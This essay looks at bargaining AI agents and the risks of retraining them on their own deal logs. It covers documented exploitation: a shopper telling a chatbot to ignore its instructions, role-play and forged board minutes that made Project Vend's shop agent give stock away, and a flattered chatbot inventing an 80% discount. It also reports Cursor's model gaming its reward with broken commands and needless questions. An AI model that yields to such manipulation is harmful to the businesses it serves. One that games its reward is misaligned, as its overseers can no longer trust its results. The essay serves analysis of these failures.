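# Retraining negotiation agents on their own deals when people exploit them

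## Bargaining agents and how they are retrained on their own deals

A bargaining agent is an AI system that makes and answers offers on behalf of a firm or a person. In the summer of 2024, George McGowan, a software engineer in London, haggled with Nibble, a chatbot on Eve Sleep's website, over a mattress listed at £940. He first told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him the mattress for £500. It rejected the bid and made a counteroffer, and they agreed on £870, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (2024). Another shopper, Akshat Giri, haggled harder and got down to £862.

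Each side of such a sale has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. For Eve Sleep, the seller, this was a floor, and for McGowan, the agent's counterpart, it was a ceiling. If the ceiling is above the floor, the gap between them is the surplus, and the deal price divides it. Neither figure is public, so suppose that Eve Sleep would have accepted as little as £850 and McGowan would have paid up to £900. The surplus is then £50, and a price of £870 gives £20 to the seller and £30 to the buyer. In general, with a floor *s*, a ceiling *b* and a price *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*), or 0.4 in this example.

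A concession is a move from one's last offer towards the other side's position. Over the chat, McGowan conceded £370 and the agent £70, though few people would consider the £500 bid serious. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse. This is the right result when the buyer's ceiling is below the seller's floor, but when the ceiling is above the floor, both sides lose the entire surplus they could have shared.

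A shop that stores the chat adds it to its deal log, the collection of conversations, offers and outcomes from an agent's past negotiations. McGowan's entry would include the £500 bid, the £870 price and all the wording in between, but not McGowan's ceiling. Without that ceiling, someone reading the entry later could not tell whether the agent had captured nearly all of the surplus or given most of it away.

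That gap matters because a firm can train on its log. An agent picks each move using a policy, a rule that takes in the conversation so far and produces the next offer or message. In agents built on language models, the policy is usually stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining updates those weights on data collected while an earlier version was in use. If some of the people in that data had learned how to talk the price down, the new version trains on their conversations along with everyone else's. McGowan expected many people to learn how, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that "people will just start sharing guides on how to get the best price".

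### Agents in use

On Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China, most sellers are private individuals who answer late and bargain badly. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025) built FishBargain, an agent that bargains for them. Its price extractor reads the buyer's current offer from the chat, including offers like "20% off", which it converts to a price by writing out the arithmetic. Its policy planner, a prompted language model, considers what the buyer might do next and picks one of seven actions, such as naming a price, countering or refusing to go lower. Each turn, the system also picks a persuasion style at random, such as stressing the item's quality or warning that it may sell out soon. If the action calls for a price, the utterance generator samples one from a bell curve with lower and upper cut-offs, using the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price, and a language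 model writes the message around it.

Kong and colleagues collected 11,130 real Xianyu dialogues for the project, and thousands of sellers tried the agent. In the team's evaluation, the full system closed 69% of negotiations, against 55% for a plain language model. Adding the price extractor alone raised the figure to 68%, which suggests that much of the trouble was keeping track of the numbers. The team also measured how good the deals were for the seller, as (deal price − lowest price) / (list price − lowest price). This is the seller's share of the surplus, using the list price in place of the buyer's ceiling, which nobody can observe. Kong and colleagues describe a higher ratio as a gain for the buyer, but by their own formula the seller gains. The ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.15, so even the full system sold much closer to the lowest price than to the list price. The team reports no retraining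 on the outcomes of FishBargain's own deals.

The same group at Alibaba then tested how well language models understand buyers. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2025) had nine models follow bargaining dialogues and pick the buyer's intent at each turn from 20 options. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55%. An agent that misreads buyers that often has a weak basis for deciding when to concede. This paper also reports no retraining on deals. Fan's *Alibaba's secondhand goods platform employs AI* (2025) reports that some 45 million customers in total were using Xianyu's AI functions by November 2025, but it does not list bargaining among those functions.

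Nibble, the chatbot in the mattress sale, works for more than 200 online sellers and has appeared on the fashion retailer ASOS, according to MediaCat UK. The retailer sets the limits. The furniture seller Industry West, for example, authorises a maximum discount that varies by product, according to Digital Commerce 360. Nibble's founders, Jamie Ettedgui and Rosie Bailey, told Lyons in *Using AI to Create a Great Customer Experience* that the negotiation algorithm draws on bargaining theory and behavioural science and is not generative AI. A language model only fills in replies to small talk, such as a customer's mention of a birthday. The system handles 25,000 negotiations a month. Ettedgui says that the AI improves as the company gathers more data, and Bailey speaks of a "self-reinforcing loop", but neither explains what changes from month to month. They could mean an algorithm that updates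 itself, or analysts who adjust a discount schedule by hand.

Walmart uses an agent as a buyer. The company has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because paying a human buyer to negotiate would have cost more than it could bring in, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues. Walmart turned to a chatbot from the start-up Pactum. The client first states its targets for price, delivery and payment, the trade-offs it would accept among them, and its red lines, according to Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. The chatbot then asks the supplier about its preferences and searches for the terms worth most to the client that the supplier would also accept. Negotiating several terms together can increase the total gain, because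 a supplier that badly wants early payment may give up more on price than early payment costs Walmart. Pactum reports deals with 68% of the suppliers approached and average savings of 3%, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*.

Claims that this system learns are common but give little detail. Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Kahn that it "gets better with each subsequent negotiation". The supply-chain association ASCM writes that Walmart's chatbot runs 2,000 negotiations at once and learns from all of them, but doesn't explain how. The most specific report is in MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, which says that the shipping company Maersk's AI system obtained better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The system could do that by accumulating records of what the supplier will accept, without any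 change to a model's weights. None of these accounts of FishBargain, Nibble or Walmart's chatbot describes a cycle of retraining a policy on the outcomes of the firm's own deals.

### Training on live outcomes in related work

Javo, a sales agent for shopping, travel and service websites, comes closer to being retrained on its own deals, although it sells without haggling. Tannenbaum, whose company makes Javo, describes in *Selling in the Wild* (2026) how it learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. The model first learned to produce the seller's next message. It was then trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from matched points in different conversations. In each pair, one message had come before progress, such as a booking, and the other before a stall or an exit, and training made the model more likely to produce the first kind. In a randomised trial on 100 websites from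 May to September 2026, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Tannenbaum had collected the conversations before the trial and froze the model during it, so Javo did not learn from its sales in the trial. Javo also has little room to concede, because another 34,000 training examples taught it constraints that include offering no discount outside a site's policy.

At least one company has used lessons from its customer service agent's deployment to train a successor. In March 2026 the software company Intercom (since renamed Fin, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*) replaced the bought-in language model at the core of its support agent with its own, Fin Apex 1.0. Intercom trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, and based the rewards on whether the agent had resolved customers'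 problems, as VentureBeat reported. Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues without human help, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In *Announcing Fin Apex*, Intercom called its set-up a "flywheel" for training further models. Fin describes Apex 2.0 as the product of lessons from Apex 1.0 in production, with new training data, and reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions. Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model, so some of that gain may not come from the data. Fin charges $0.99 per resolved issue, so the result it rewards in training is very close to the one it is paid for. However, a support customer and the company mostly want the same thing, unlike two parties haggling over a price.

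Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has the fastest retraining cycle on record. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company releases a version of its Composer model to users, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained an invalid tool command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks where it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later the model put off risky edits by asking users needless questions,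 because the reward did not penalize code it never wrote, and Cursor had to change the reward again. Cursor released a newer version in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits harder synthetic tasks and targeted feedback for the improvement, and does not mention the five-hour cycle.

A firm could easily repeat Cursor's first mistake with a deal log. If it kept only completed sales because it assumed that negotiations without a price were useless for training, its agent would receive no penalty for causing an impasse.

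### The argument in five premises

Firms have bargaining agents that deal with the public, and other firms have shown that a model can learn from its own live results. The worry is what happens when someone combines the two. The argument for this worry has five premises, and its conclusion depends on all of them. In the invented example used here, a shop's agent sells a mattress for no less than £850 and lowers its price by £10 whenever a shopper repeats a bid.

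1. Some people exploit agents that concede readily. Exploitation means gaining concessions from a weakness of the agent that the counterpart could not have gained from a competent human in the same post. (In Anthropic's Project Vend, for instance, staff talked an AI shopkeeper into discounts.) At the invented shop someone notices the £10 steps, repeats one bid until the price has fallen to £850, and posts the method online.

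2. The losses show in the deal log in a form that training turns into a reason to concede less. Nobody has marked the entries as exploitation. The log simply contains many chats in which a shopper repeated a bid, the agent came down and the shop earned little above its floor, next to others in which the agent held its price and sold for more. The shop might apply offline reinforcement learning, which looks for a more rewarding policy in a fixed log without trying new moves during training. The new policy then comes down less often after a repeated bid.

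3. The retrained agent concedes less to everyone, honest counterparts included. The name for this change is hardening: the same behaviour by the counterpart now gets a smaller concession. A shopper who repeats a bid of £860 because £860 is all the money there is types much the same words as a shopper following the posted method. The agent holds out against both. The honest one leaves, and with that goes a sale that would have suited both sides.

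4. People respond with tactics that call for still more firmness. Repetition has stopped working, so shoppers open with absurdly low bids, invent offers from rival shops, or abandon the chat and come back an hour later. Some who used to bargain plainly take up the same tricks, since plain bargaining no longer gets them a reasonable price. These chats fill the next log, and the shop trains on it again.

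5. The process ends somewhere worse than it need have. This premise asks for more than a tougher agent, because an agent that used to give money away to anyone who repeated a bid probably ought to become tougher. It requires a comparison with another policy within the shop's reach, for instance one that ignores repetition from the start but still gives way to a shopper with a good reason. "Worse" can also mean different things. The shop may earn less, honest shoppers may pay more, or more negotiations may end in an impasse although a surplus was there to share. These need not go together, and a shop could find its profits up while its customers do worse.

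## When a customer is exploiting a bargaining agent, with recorded cases

Any successful haggler costs the seller money, but under the first premise this is exploitation only if a competent human in the same post, with the same authority, instructions and information, would not have made the concession. A chatbot that cannot give discounts should be compared with a night clerk who cannot give them either, not with the owner of the shop.

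Hard bargaining is not exploitation under this definition. Akshat Giri, the more stubborn of the two mattress buyers, pushed harder against an agent that the retailer had set up to make concessions. A human salesperson with the same price floor might easily have conceded as much. George McGowan tried and failed to exploit the chatbot by ordering it to ignore its instructions. His attempt counts as exploitation because no salesperson would obey such an order from a customer.

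Bluffing is usually acceptable too. A buyer who would pay £900 but swears that £860 is the limit is hiding a reservation price, as people do in most haggling, and a human seller couldn't see the true figure either. A bluff becomes exploitation when it works on the agent but wouldn't fool any competent human.

Fraud is harder to classify because it depends on whether the customer is honest, while exploitation depends on how the agent compares with a person. A forged quote from a rival shop is fraud, but it is also exploitation only if it fools the agent and would not have fooled an experienced salesperson.

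A customer can benefit from an agent's mistake without exploiting the agent. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, although the airline had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this kind of error a confabulation, in which the system lacks the answer and makes up something that sounds like policy. Moffatt was not exploiting the chatbot, because the promise came in reply to an honest question. A shopper who notices a mistaken price and orders twenty mattresses at it is exploiting the agent, at least if a human clerk would have noticed the mistake while taking the order.

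One weakness of the definition is that it requires guessing what a human seller would have done, and human sellers differ. At the invented mattress shop, a patient human might well have come down £10 or £20 for a shopper who kept repeating a bid, but no competent one would have dropped to the floor price on repetition alone. Haggling turns into exploitation somewhere between the two, and nobody could say exactly where. Most cases that reach the public are far past that point, so they are easier to judge than much of what a deal log would contain.

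A firm still has good reason to try to tell these cases apart, because the remedies differ. If customers submit forged papers, someone needs to check them, and if a figure is wrong, it needs to be corrected. Hard bargaining may need no remedy. Conceding less is the right remedy only when the agent gives in too easily.

### Project Vend

The fullest public record of a selling agent dealing with its customers over several rounds is *Project Vend*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if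 its balance fell below zero.

The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately began testing the limits of the agent, Claudius. They talked it into issuing many discount codes, which many other people then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when staff made up 99% of the customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

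Those concessions fit the definition well, because a competent shopkeeper would have refused most of them and stuck to the new plan. The rest of the shop's losses fit less well. Employees started a craze for metal cubes, but the losses on them were mostly Claudius's own mistake. It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of them to sell at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15.

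Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. For the near term, the company proposed stronger prompts and better tools. It mentioned reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions only as a possibility for later.

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes what the company did instead. It moved Claudius to newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. It added a system for tracking customers, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links so that Claudius could collect the money before placing an order. It also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, ruled out any margin below 50% and had to approve all financial decisions.

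After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. That was a poor trade, because a refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, not just part of it as a discount does. For example, a shop that sells $10 items would save $200 by cutting its 25% discounts from 100 to 20, but would lose that $200 if its refunds rose from 10 to 30. These numbers are hypothetical because Anthropic published the percentages without the counts. Even the counts wouldn't fully explain the rise in refunds, since customers may simply have asked for more of them once discounts were scarce.

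The manager, Seymour Cash, denied more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. The shop began to make money, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

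Procedures helped more. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Prices tended to go up and waits got longer. Some of this only corrected quotes that had been unrealistic, but the higher prices applied to everyone who asked for a new product, including people who had never tried to talk the agent into anything. The third premise predicts the same effect for a retrained agent.

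Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up, with no clean break between the phases. The shop also expanded to New York and London, and a third agent began selling custom T-shirts and stress balls, many of them at a decent profit. The staff who were the shop's customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted a certain way on a name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee was the shop's real chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. An engineer proposed fixing a price for onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

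This looks partly like the fourth premise, in which people answer a tougher agent with new tactics. But the staff were playing, not trying to save money, and the novelty was wearing off anyway. Most of their new tricks also didn't call for tougher pricing; the right response to a false report of a vote, for example, is to check the vote.

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent the shop to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's Joanna Stern looked after the machine for three weeks and wrote an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The newsroom started with the earlier version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. The agent kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages drawing the agent into a fictional role, until it declared a day when everything was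 free. Another cited a nonexistent company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which went to staff for free. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Then the journalist who had sent the 140 messages returned with a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to these papers, the board had suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

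Outside an agreed test, this would be fraud. It was also exploitation, because a competent human manager would have checked with a board member before giving away the stock. Stern thought the document looked official but was obviously AI-generated, and the supposed board members were in the same Slack chat. The newsroom case may make such agents look weaker than they are in commercial use, though. Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the model lost track of its instructions because the long conversations had filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time.

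Anthropic never trained a model for the shop, and it added no new defences against manipulation. Its team rewrote prompts and procedures, and customers looked for other ways to exploit the agent. So exploitation, tightening and new tactics can follow one another without any retraining. Project Vend doesn't show whether training a model on Claudius's own sales would have made it tougher, or tougher in the right places.

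### A discount code, a $1 car and a buy-back offer

In early February 2026, the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit. The shop had a chatbot that answered questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. and had worked well for more than six months. Then one customer talked to it for an hour, getting it to demonstrate its arithmetic, moving on to percentages off an imaginary order and pretending to be impressed, according to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

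The code did not work at the checkout. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts that the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 anyway and wrote the code in the comments. If that figure was the price before the discount, the discount would have been worth at least £6,400. The owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue, and the owner refunded the deposit.

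This is about as clear a case of exploitation as there could be, because a human night clerk with no authority over prices would have told the customer to ask the owner in the morning. However, the only source is the owner's post, and the customer might describe the hour differently. The chatbot was also not meant to bargain at all, but the customer found that it would make concessions, which its owner had never thought it could do.

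Whether such a promise binds the business is a separate question. Hinojosa distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which is what the business allowed it to do, from its apparent authority, which is what the business led customers to believe it could do, and so argues that businesses should generally be liable for what their chatbots promise. Hinojosa treats the British case as easier because of the customer's behaviour. Someone who has spent an hour pushing a discount up to 80% can hardly claim to have relied innocently on the shop's word. The legal test and the definition of exploitation agree here but could differ in other cases, because apparent authority depends on what a customer could reasonably believe, while exploitation depends on what a competent employee would have done.

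In 2023, a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. This older case is just as easy to classify, because no salesperson would have agreed to that price, whatever the customer said.

BMW Toronto's chatbot is a harder case. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli, whose 2021 BMW X3 was at the dealership for repairs, asked whether the dealer would buy it back. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of $27,162.79 in Canadian dollars, the exact amount he still owed on the car. Giacomelli countered with $28,500, according to Jalopnik, or $28,000, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn called the counter-offer reasonable and suggested settling the deal that afternoon. A member of the sales staff then phoned to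 say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake and the real figure was $20,000. Carscoops reports that Giacomelli had not known Quinn was an AI. The dealer honoured the original $27,162.79 offer after the public broadcaster CBC contacted it.

A customer, Giacomelli, received about $7,000 more than the dealer had meant to pay because of an error in a message from its chatbot, Quinn. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, treats the event as a malfunction, which seems more accurate than calling it exploitation. The sales manager told CBC that a human employee had miscommunicated, leading Quinn to mistake the loan balance for the dealer's offer. A competent human given the same muddled message might have sent the same text. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) says instead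 that the chatbot itself confused the two figures. In either case, Giacomelli used no tricks and had every reason to believe the offer.

The counter-offer is harder to classify as exploitation. Giacomelli made it just to see what would happen, and Jalopnik reports that the chatbot raised no objection to a figure $1,337 higher. An agent that never objects to a higher figure has the sort of weakness that people exploit. Yet asking for a bit more is ordinary haggling, and Giacomelli could not have known that Quinn would put up no resistance. The dealer never paid the extra money.

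BMW Toronto then decided that only human employees, not the chatbot, would present buy-back offers. It is also making changes so that customers know when they are dealing with AI. Neither the dealer nor the British shop owner is on record as having retrained an agent. Cancelling the order was cheaper for the shop, and the obvious choice for the dealer was to have employees handle the offers again.

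However, firms cannot always cancel. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt damages. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that in March 2026 Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, reminded businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied the agents. The more often a firm has to honour its agent's promises, the more it gains by making the agent stingier, whether the promises came from exploitation or from the agent's own errors.

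### "Refund only" on Chinese shopping platforms

People can exploit a fixed rule in much the same way, and China's shopping platforms are an example on a far larger scale. In 2021 Pinduoduo, a discount shopping platform, began refunding buyers of perishables without requiring them to return the product. The rule spread to every category of goods and was normal across the industry by 2023, according to TechNode (2025). Fan (2025) explains in *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* that platforms could issue these refunds without the merchant's approval.

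Some people made a business of exploiting the rule. On Xianyu (Goofish in English), the second-hand marketplace where FishBargain haggles, people posted several times an hour offering to get goods from shopping platforms at up to 40% off, Caixin Global (2024) reported. They triggered refunds by claiming, for example, that an item was the wrong size or that the merchant had sent the wrong thing. McGowan had expected people to share guides, but these sellers went further and offered to get the discount for the buyer.

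False claims of this kind are fraud. They are also close to exploitation, if we treat the refund rule as the agent. Merchants complained that the platforms paid out without properly investigating, and a competent refund clerk would at least have asked for evidence before giving away a merchant's stock.

On 22 April 2025 Pinduoduo, Taobao, JD.com, Douyin and Kuaishou all announced changes to their refund policies, after what Caixin Global (2025) calls widespread abuse. Merchants would now handle refund requests made after delivery. The platforms were responding partly to Chinese authorities, who had told them to stop forcing such refunds on merchants by July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025), which cites Reuters. Chen, in the South China Morning Post, also reports that regulators directed Pinduoduo's owner to fix the practice.

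The merchants lost goods and revenue while the platforms attracted shoppers, which may be why the rule lasted four years. A firm whose agent gives away the firm's own money would have reason to act sooner. The case closely matches the worry about retraining in one respect, because the new policy makes no exception for honest customers. Someone who receives a crate of rotten fruit must now persuade the merchant who sent it.

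### How common exploitation is and what it costs

Stories like these show that exploitation happens, but not how often, because none of them gives the total number of users or negotiations. The British owner did not say how many people had used the chatbot in its six good months. Nibble's agents handle 25,000 negotiations a month, and the public record is consistent with shoppers exploiting 25 of them (one in a thousand) or 2,500 (one in ten).

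The success rate in Project Vend doesn't show how often ordinary customers would exploit an agent. Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters were trying to break the agent with its owner's permission, and most shoppers are unlikely to send a vending machine 140 messages. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has moved on to stores and cafés run by AI agents, where members of the public may soon provide a better test.

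Collections of incidents do not solve the problem, because they depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database includes the Journal's shop based on news reports. It lists the AI as the main cause and classes the outcome as unintentional, although the reporters intended it. A count based on such labels would mix exploitation with malfunction, and it would miss small cases. A shopper who gets an extra £10 off by repeating a bid is unlikely to tell a newspaper, and the shop may never notice. A firm that does notice has a good reason to keep quiet, since others could learn the method from the publicity.

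Even for "refund only", which affected a whole industry, the figures are poor. Chinese courts handled about 500 disputes over such refunds between 2021 and July 2024, with a peak of 249 in 2023, according to KrASIA. This counts only lawsuits, and few merchants would sue over a small refund. KrASIA also cites a survey in which 72.64% of all requests for such refunds were on Pinduoduo, 38.68% on Taobao and 11.32% on JD.com. These add up to more than 122%, so they cannot be shares of requests and may instead be shares of respondents.

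The costs are also unclear. The British shop faced a discount worth thousands of pounds but ended up paying nothing. BMW Toronto and Air Canada did pay, but for errors their customers had not caused. Stern reported that the Journal's shop was more than $1,000 in the red, but the loss in the article's headline was hundreds of dollars, and the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. In these accounts, no business paid a large sum to an outsider who exploited its AI agent.

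If exploitation is expensive, it is probably through small losses that nobody reports. Suppose each exploiter of Nibble's agents got an extra £10 off. If one shopper in a thousand did this, the retailers would lose £250 a month between them, which would hardly justify an afternoon of an engineer's time. If one in ten did, they would lose £25,000 a month, and retraining the agent might be worthwhile.

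## Experiments on how people bargain with machines

Project Vend and the chatbot cases show that people can exploit an agent, but they don't show whether people treat a machine differently from a human in the same position. To test this, researchers tell some participants that they face a person and others that they face a machine, and keep the rest of the task the same.

Three kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse in the results. People may offer a machine less than they would offer a person, accept a favour from it without returning one, or search for weaknesses by changing their approach until it gives in. All three can cost a firm money, but competent human sellers also face the first two. The first premise depends mostly on the search for weaknesses, which experimenters have studied least.

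### Two bargaining games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both receive their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below 40% of the total, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. They reject fewer when they believe they are playing against a computer. Rejecting a low offer is partly a way to punish the proposer, and many people probably see little point in punishing a computer. Even so, participants in an early experiment by Sanfey and colleagues rejected many of a computer's unequal offers, according to *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*.

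The alternating-offer game lets the responder reject an offer and make a counteroffer, but delay makes a deal worth less to both sides. The economists Ochs and Roth tested a version in 1989 with up to three stages and, in effect, 100 points to divide. The first mover makes the offers in stages one and three, and the second mover in stage two. A point's value to the first mover falls to 0.6 of the original in stage two and 0.36 in stage three, while its value to the second mover falls to 0.4 and then 0.16.

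Two perfectly selfish players could work out the result by reasoning backwards from stage three. There, the first mover could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to them. The second mover would have to offer 60 points in stage two, because 60 × 0.6 = 36, and would keep 40 points, worth 16 to them. An opening offer of 16 should therefore be enough to get a deal at once. This game is closer to haggling over a mattress than the ultimatum game is, since either side can counter and both lose by delaying.

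### Returning a machine's favours

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 participants. Each participant played one game, once, with either an anonymous human or an AI. In the Trust game, for example, the first player can stop, which leaves both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same game.

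The table gives the share of participants who made the cooperative choice in five of the experiments. The other four repeated the Trust and Chicken games with different descriptions of the AI.

| Game | Participants | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 403 (both roles) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
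| Reciprocity, final move | 326 (both roles) | 43% | 22% |

Distrust doesn't explain why people cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones. In the Trust game, 79% of second players expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83% expected an AI to. Yet once they knew the partner had cooperated, their odds of cooperating in return were about a sixth as high with the AI. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. If it did, people should also have cooperated less with AI in the Stag Hunt, where a player who lets down a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. The difference there was small and not statistically significant.

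In the Reciprocity game, the second player could take a risk to help the first with no prospect of extra gain. The first player then chose between sharing the proceeds and taking everything. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if they had taken it from an AI.

The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are weaker than the one for the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Other research supports the overall pattern, though. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covered 162 studies and found that people behaved less generously towards artificial agents than towards humans but trusted them about as much. Its literature search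 ended in February 2024, so it missed most of the work on language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports in its title that people expect these models to cooperate too.

Karpus and colleagues call this behaviour exploitation, using the word more broadly than the first premise does. Their AI copied human players, so it had no weakness that a human lacked. They measured people's failure to return a favour. This matters in haggling because sellers often lower a price hoping the buyer will raise their offer in return. If buyers feel less obliged to do so when the seller is a machine, the machine gains less from the same concession.

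People don't always treat machines worse. In a study by Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), participants sharing out resources treated AI and human partners similarly, although the researchers had expected more discrimination against AI. Participants favoured whichever partner had made the same decisions as they had. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), cited in the group-bargaining study by Godazgar and colleagues described below, report that language-model agents overcame the "machine penalty" when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. If that also holds for haggling, an agent would gain little goodwill from large concessions.

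*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Among second players in the Trust game, 66% cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, a far smaller drop than among Americans, from 75% to 34%. Japanese participants who took advantage of an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

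The team concludes that the tendency is absent in Japan, but the data are too weak to establish this. The team calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed there. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. The Japanese data also date from summer 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

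### Bargaining with a language model

Japanese participants did treat an AI differently in a more recent experiment that involved actual bargaining. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 participants at the University of Osaka play the three-stage game for ten rounds. One group of 26 played against each other and another 26 played against GPT-5.4. The last 26 also played against GPT-5.4, but the points they let it keep could become another participant's pay. At the end, the software drew one round for each person in this group and paid out either their own points or the points that an AI in the same role had won from somebody else.

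The mean opening offer was 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. This gap of 3.5 points is modest, but it remained when Fu and colleagues controlled for the round and for participants' characteristics. People offered an equal split in 27 of 130 rounds with a human, but only 9 of 130 with the AI. Nearly everyone offered more than the 16 points that a purely selfish player would offer.

When the AI's earnings could go to a person, the mean offer was 38.3, almost the same as without that link. Fu and colleagues suggest that moving first was such an advantage in this game that concern for the other person had little effect on offers. The groups were also small, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the link raised offers by about three points, which would have closed most of the gap.

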